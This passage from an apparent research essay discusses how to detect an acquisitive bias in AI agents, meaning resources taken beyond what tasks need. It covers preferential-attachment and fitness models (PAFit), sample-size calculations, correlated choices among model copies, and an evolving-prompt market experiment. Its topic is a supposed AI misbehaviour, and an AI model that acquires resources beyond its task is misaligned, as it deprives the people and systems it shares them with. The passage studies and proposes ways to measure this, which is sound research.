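| The same agent identifier | GPT-6 Sol | 91% | 19% |
| The same agent identifier | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 22% |
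| The same identifier, plus an instruction to choose at random and independently | GPT-6 Sol | 61% | 18% |
| The same identifier, plus an instruction to choose at random and independently | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69% | 40% |
| The same identifier, labelled as a record's instead of an agent's | GPT-6 Sol | 59% | 19% |

Judging by their choices, the models seemed to read the identifier as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. Without an identifier, GPT-6 Sol's copies agreed in 39% of groups, close to the 33% expected by chance, so sharing the same weights and prompt was not enough to make them act together.

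Different identifiers did not guarantee independent choices either. One common format begins with the time of creation, so identifiers created together start with the same digits and have almost the same value. With these identifiers, copies of GPT-6 Sol took part 95% of the time and copies of Gemini 93%, instead of a third of the time. If taking part had meant claiming a resource, the identifier format would have made the whole type look very acquisitive.

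By contrast, numbering GPT-6 Sol's copies from 1 to 4 made them diverge. Copy 1 took part in 92% of groups, copy 2 in 2%, copy 3 in 100% and copy 4 in 34%. An operator who gave copies permanent numbers could therefore create lasting differences between agents with identical weights, and those differences might compound like fitness. The experiment tested only single decisions, so it could not show whether the differences would compound.

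A type might also include models from different developers. Given the same identifiers, GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models made the same choice in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with 53% expected by chance. But Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that mixed these models.

Agreement also depended on how the prompt described the situation. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari's *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), 17 copies of a model moved around a circle, choosing each time whether to advance, stay or go back, without being instructed to line up. Copies of GPT-5.4 mini lined up in all 12 runs when they read summary statistics of the others' positions, but in none of 24 when they read a histogram. Copies of Claude did the reverse at the larger of two step sizes, lining up in all 12 runs with a histogram and in none of the six with summary statistics.

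*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that language models are much better than people at settling on the same action but much worse at choosing different ones. Copies that should spread out over several resources might therefore crowd onto one. Operators can avoid some of this by giving each copy its own random number. In the experiment with groups of four, copies that received a random number took part exactly when the number was below a third, in all 768 answers.

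## How could data tell these descriptions apart?

The best data would track each agent's gains over time, identify its type and cover many independent runs. A snapshot of agents' holdings is not enough to tell the descriptions apart, because luck, an early start, skill and an acquisitive bias can all leave a few agents far ahead. Evidence that richer agents gain faster is not enough either.

### Rich-get-richer or fit-get-richer?

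Golosovsky compares preferential attachment with a model in which a node's existing links don't affect how fast it gains new ones. Each node has a fixed fitness η and gains links at random at a rate of η times a factor that depends only on its age. Among nodes of the same age, those with more links tend to be fitter, so they also tend to gain new links faster. If fitness varies widely enough, nodes with K links gain new ones at an average rate proportional to K + 1. Preferential attachment with a small constant added gives the same growth equation.

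For example, suppose agents earn at fixed rates that average one unit per day and follow an exponential distribution. After ten days, agents with 20 units will then earn 1.9 units per day on average, and agents with 10 units will earn 1.0. Giving one of these agents another ten units would not change its earnings, even though having more money appears to increase them.

Golosovsky concludes that averages over similar nodes cannot distinguish the two models. Individual histories are more informative because, under basic preferential attachment, nodes of the same age should follow similar paths. The measured paths of scientific papers diverge strongly, which suggests that the papers differ in fitness.

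Histories alone can still fail, though. In the example above, a population of identical agents that each gain at a rate of (K + 1)/(t + 1) after t days would produce exactly the same histories with the same probabilities. (This is a standard result about Pólya processes, not one of Golosovsky's.)

A random grant, like the one in the simulated Nepalese town, can help tell these descriptions apart because it changes an agent's holdings without changing its fitness. Researchers can also help rule out luck by running the same AI agent many times, which they can't do with the history of a web page.

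*Nonparametric estimation of the preferential attachment function from one network snapshot* (Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira, 2021) estimates preferential attachment by dividing the number of nodes with more than k links by the number with exactly k, then correcting for a bias at large k. In a network of Enron emails, this gave an exponent of 1.01, compared with 0.93 from the full record.

But the method assumes that nodes differ only in how many links they have. Whenever the number of nodes with k links falls as a power of k, the formula gives attachment roughly proportional to k, even if differences in fitness alone produced the pattern.

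### What each kind of edge would look like

The table shows what to expect when biased agents compete with unbiased ones. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the biased side's holdings to the unbiased side's. Both sides start with equal holdings, except in the second row, and the numbers assume the biased side has a 5% edge.

| Kind of edge | Gap in holdings | Ratio of holdings | Log-odds |
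|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Widens | Rises to about 1.05 at most | Rise by about 0.05 at most, then stay flat |
| Head start only | Widens in proportion to total holdings | Stays at its starting value | Flat, but above zero |
| Multiplicative | Widens faster than total holdings | Rises without limit | Rise in a straight line, by 0.049 per turnover |
| State-dependent | Widens at a changing rate, or narrows | Changes speed with circumstances or holdings | Follow a curve or a series of steps |
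| Type-shared, all copies against other agents | As for multiplicative | As for multiplicative | As for multiplicative |
| Type-shared, one copy against another | Depends on luck | No trend | No trend |

If nothing is ever lost, there are no turnovers to count, and the log-odds under the multiplicative description instead rise by about 0.12 each time the unbiased side's holdings grow tenfold.

The gap can widen under every description, so a widening gap is weak evidence for any one of them. The time of measurement also matters. After one turnover, an additive and a multiplicative edge of 5% both give log-odds of about 0.05. After 20 turnovers, the additive edge still gives about 0.05, while the multiplicative edge gives 0.98.

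### Estimating attachment and fitness together

PAFit is a method for estimating the effect of holdings and the effect of fitness at the same time. Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira (2016), in *Joint estimation of preferential attachment and node fitness in growing complex networks*, introduced it, and a later paper, Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira (2017), in *PAFit*, describes the software. The method assumes that node i gains the next link with probability proportional to

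A_k × η_i

where k is the node's current number of links. A_k can have any shape, and A_k = k gives the Bianconi-Barabási model. The estimation works as follows:

1. The user supplies a list of links, each with a source, a target and a time. For agents, each row could be a payment, with the payer, the recipient and the date.
2. The program works out how many links each node had at the start of each time step, and how many it gained during that step.
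3. It looks for the values of A_k and η_i that make the observed gains most probable. If z_i(t) is the number of links that node i gained in step t, the program maximises the sum of z_i(t) × ln(A_k η_i / Σ_j A_k η_j) over all nodes and steps, where each k is that node's own number of links at the time.
4. With a separate fitness for every node, the program could easily mistake noise for fitness. It therefore adds two penalties, one that favours a smooth A_k close to a power of k, and one that pulls every fitness towards 1.
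5. To set the strength of the penalties, it fits the model to the first 75% of new links and checks how well the result predicts the other 25%. It then fits the model again to all the data.
6. The output is a value of A_k for each number of links (or range of numbers) and a fitness for each node, with margins of error.

These outputs can distinguish between several rows of the table. If A_k rises in proportion to k and biased agents have a fitness of 1.05, the network model fits. If A_k is flat and their fitness is 1.05, biased agents gain faster, but their existing holdings don't speed up their gains, so the advantage is additive. If A_k rises and their fitness is 1, any lead comes from a head start or luck.

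Pham and colleagues estimated an attachment exponent of 0.52 for a simulated network whose true exponent was 0.5. When they ignored fitness, they got 0.60, because they were then attributing some of the effect of fitness to holdings. They also analysed 1,498 researchers who study networks, among whom Barabási had the highest estimated fitness, 1.42. The exponent there was 1.00, so a scientist with twice as many collaborators was about twice as likely to gain another.

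Among about 47,000 Facebook users, however, the exponent for posts on a user's wall was only about 0.43, and Pham and colleagues found that fitness mattered more than past posts.

A 5% edge would be hard to detect in a single agent. If gains arrive independently, an agent needs about 1,600 of them before a 5% edge is twice its standard error. PAFit's penalty also pulls fitness estimates towards 1, which shrinks small differences. Giving all copies of a model one shared fitness would help with both problems, but would require changing PAFit.

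### What would have to change for AI agents?

PAFit assumes that A_k and every node's fitness stay constant, and its basic version also assumes no losses. Pham and colleagues say it can handle losses if they happen independently of gains and do not depend on A_k or fitness. An agent with a bias toward keeping resources would break this condition, because its bias affects what it loses. An analyst would need to record losses as well as gains, use current holdings for k, and estimate a loss rate for each type.

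It also matters whether losses fall more heavily on large holders. *The effect of preferential node deletion on the structure of networks* (Budnick, Biham and Katzav, 2025) finds that a growing network's structure is robust when nodes disappear at random but sensitive when well-connected nodes are more likely to disappear.

Repeated trades cause a different problem. A customer with a standing order might pay the same agent 50 times after making one decision, and PAFit would count 50 separate choices. Similarly, a single payment of $100 is not 100 independent gains of $1. *Choosing to Grow a Graph* (2018) treats each new link as a choice among the available nodes, using a model economists apply to consumer choices. The model can include both preferential attachment and fitness, and an analyst could add a term for whether two agents have traded before.

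If an agent's traits change, PAFit's estimate is at best an average. The simplest remedy is to fit the model separately to different periods or circumstances. *Temporal network analysis via a degree-corrected Cox model* (2025) goes further by letting every node's parameters vary over time and testing whether they do.

Even a perfect estimate of fitness would not separate skill from acquisitiveness, so researchers would also have to measure how much each agent takes beyond what its tasks require.

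### How many runs would a test need?

Suppose biased and unbiased agents each start with half of a fixed pool, which then turns over 20 times. With a 5% advantage, the biased agents' log-odds should rise from zero to 20 × ln 1.05, or about 0.98, which is a share of about 73%.

Chance also moves the log-odds. If the pool has 100 units and each turnover allocates every unit independently, the log-odds typically move by about 0.2 per turnover through chance alone, or about 0.9 over 20 turnovers. Rounding this up to 1 allows for swings in the agents' behaviour. An unbiased group's log-odds would then rise by 0.98 or more in about one run in six, so a single run would prove little.

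Averaging over n independent runs divides the chance spread by √n. For an 80% chance of detecting the edge at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs needed is about

(2.8 × chance spread / expected rise)²

| Chance spread after 20 turnovers | Runs needed for a 5% edge | Runs needed for a 1% edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 50 |
| 1 | 9 | 200 |
| 2 | 33 | 790 |

These numbers apply if the experimenter already knows the chance spread. Estimating it from the same runs would take two or three more runs when few are needed. Comparing biased runs with control runs, in which neither side is biased, would take about twice the original number of each kind (17 and 17 for a 5% edge and a spread of 1).

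Longer runs also help, because the effect of a steady edge grows faster than random variation. Making each run four times as long cuts the number of runs needed to about a quarter, provided neither side loses everything.

Geneticists use the same approach to tell natural selection from random changes in how common a gene variant is. Lynch and Ho (2020), in *The Limits to Estimating Population-Genetic Parameters with Temporal Data*, estimate a variant's advantage from the slope of its log-odds over time. The estimate is too low if the variant starts so rare that chance dominates, which is a good reason to start the two groups of agents level.

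In *Quantifying Selection with Pool-Seq Time Series Data*, Taus, Futschik and Schlötterer (2017) found through simulations that population size and the number of replicates affected accuracy most, while more precise measurements helped little. With six replicate populations of 300 over 60 generations, they could detect a 5% advantage more than 80% of the time if the variant initially made up between 10% and 80% of the population.

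None of this works unless the runs are independent. If they all used the same tasks in the same order, one task that happened to suit the biased agents would raise their log-odds in every run.

### A market in which prompts evolve

So far the test assumes that each type keeps its initial traits. If operators copy and rewrite the prompts of successful agents, traits can change both through selection and through the rewriting itself. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues designed an October 2026 experiment that separates these two causes (*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, 2026).

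Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, that differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, they attempted an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, and the other charged them 1 for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

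When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the rules or how well they had done.

A neutral condition had no money. In each round, two randomly chosen agents left, and rewritten prompts from other randomly chosen agents replaced theirs. Any trend in this condition must come from the rewriting or from chance.

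| Condition (10 runs each) | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the first market, but selection may not explain the whole rise, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition. That smaller rise could be due to chance. Final accuracy was significantly higher with fines than in the neutral condition, but token use was not.

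The evidence for selection is stronger in the market that charged for tokens, where both measures fell while the neutral ones rose. Accuracy collapsed there, although nothing penalised accurate answers, because agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. An acquisitive habit could spread the same way if it tended to accompany a trait the market rewarded.

Luck alone also produced some concentration. Each founding agent started as 5% of the population, but the descendants of the most successful founder made up on average 32% of the final population in the neutral condition, compared with 93% in the market that charged for tokens.

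The experiment did not test acquisitive bias, and a larger balance did not help an agent earn more. The runs were also too short to detect a slight edge. The neutral population replaced itself only about 2.4 times. Over that period, a 5% edge would raise the log-odds by about 0.12, compared with a chance spread of about 1. By the formula above, detecting that edge would take roughly 550 runs.

A version of the experiment could let agents request more resources than their tasks need. If requests also grew in the neutral condition, the rewriting would be a likely source of the bias.

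### Which existing records could researchers reanalyse?

Pilgrim and colleagues released their code, data, transcripts and evolved prompts. Researchers could check whether the neutral prompts became more acquisitive, though arithmetic problems offer little to acquire. The code is probably the most useful part because anyone could add a resource for agents to acquire.

The town economy has the best public record of holdings. Regmi and colleagues released every transaction and each agent's wealth history for all 91 runs, which could be used to estimate whether richer agents gain faster. But all the agents in a run use the same model and the same basic specification, so there is no biased type to compare with an unbiased one. Few of the runs are long. The simulation platform is not public, so outsiders can't add a biased type and run it again.

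*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) provides data on attention on Moltbook, covering 11,874 agents over 30 days. The data set gives the time of each post and comment. It also has a field for the time of each upvote, but there are slightly fewer engagement records (158,924) than posts and comments combined, so it can include few individual upvotes, if any. It does not list the model or system prompt each agent used, and it records only about twice a day which posts were visible.

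Comments on Moltbook are also far from independent. Mukherjee and colleagues found 5,479 bursts in which at least five agents reacted to the same post within ten minutes. PAFit would treat each reaction as an independent choice and so overstate the evidence.

None of these records compares what an agent took with what its task needed, so they could help estimate A_k but not the advantage from an acquisitive bias.
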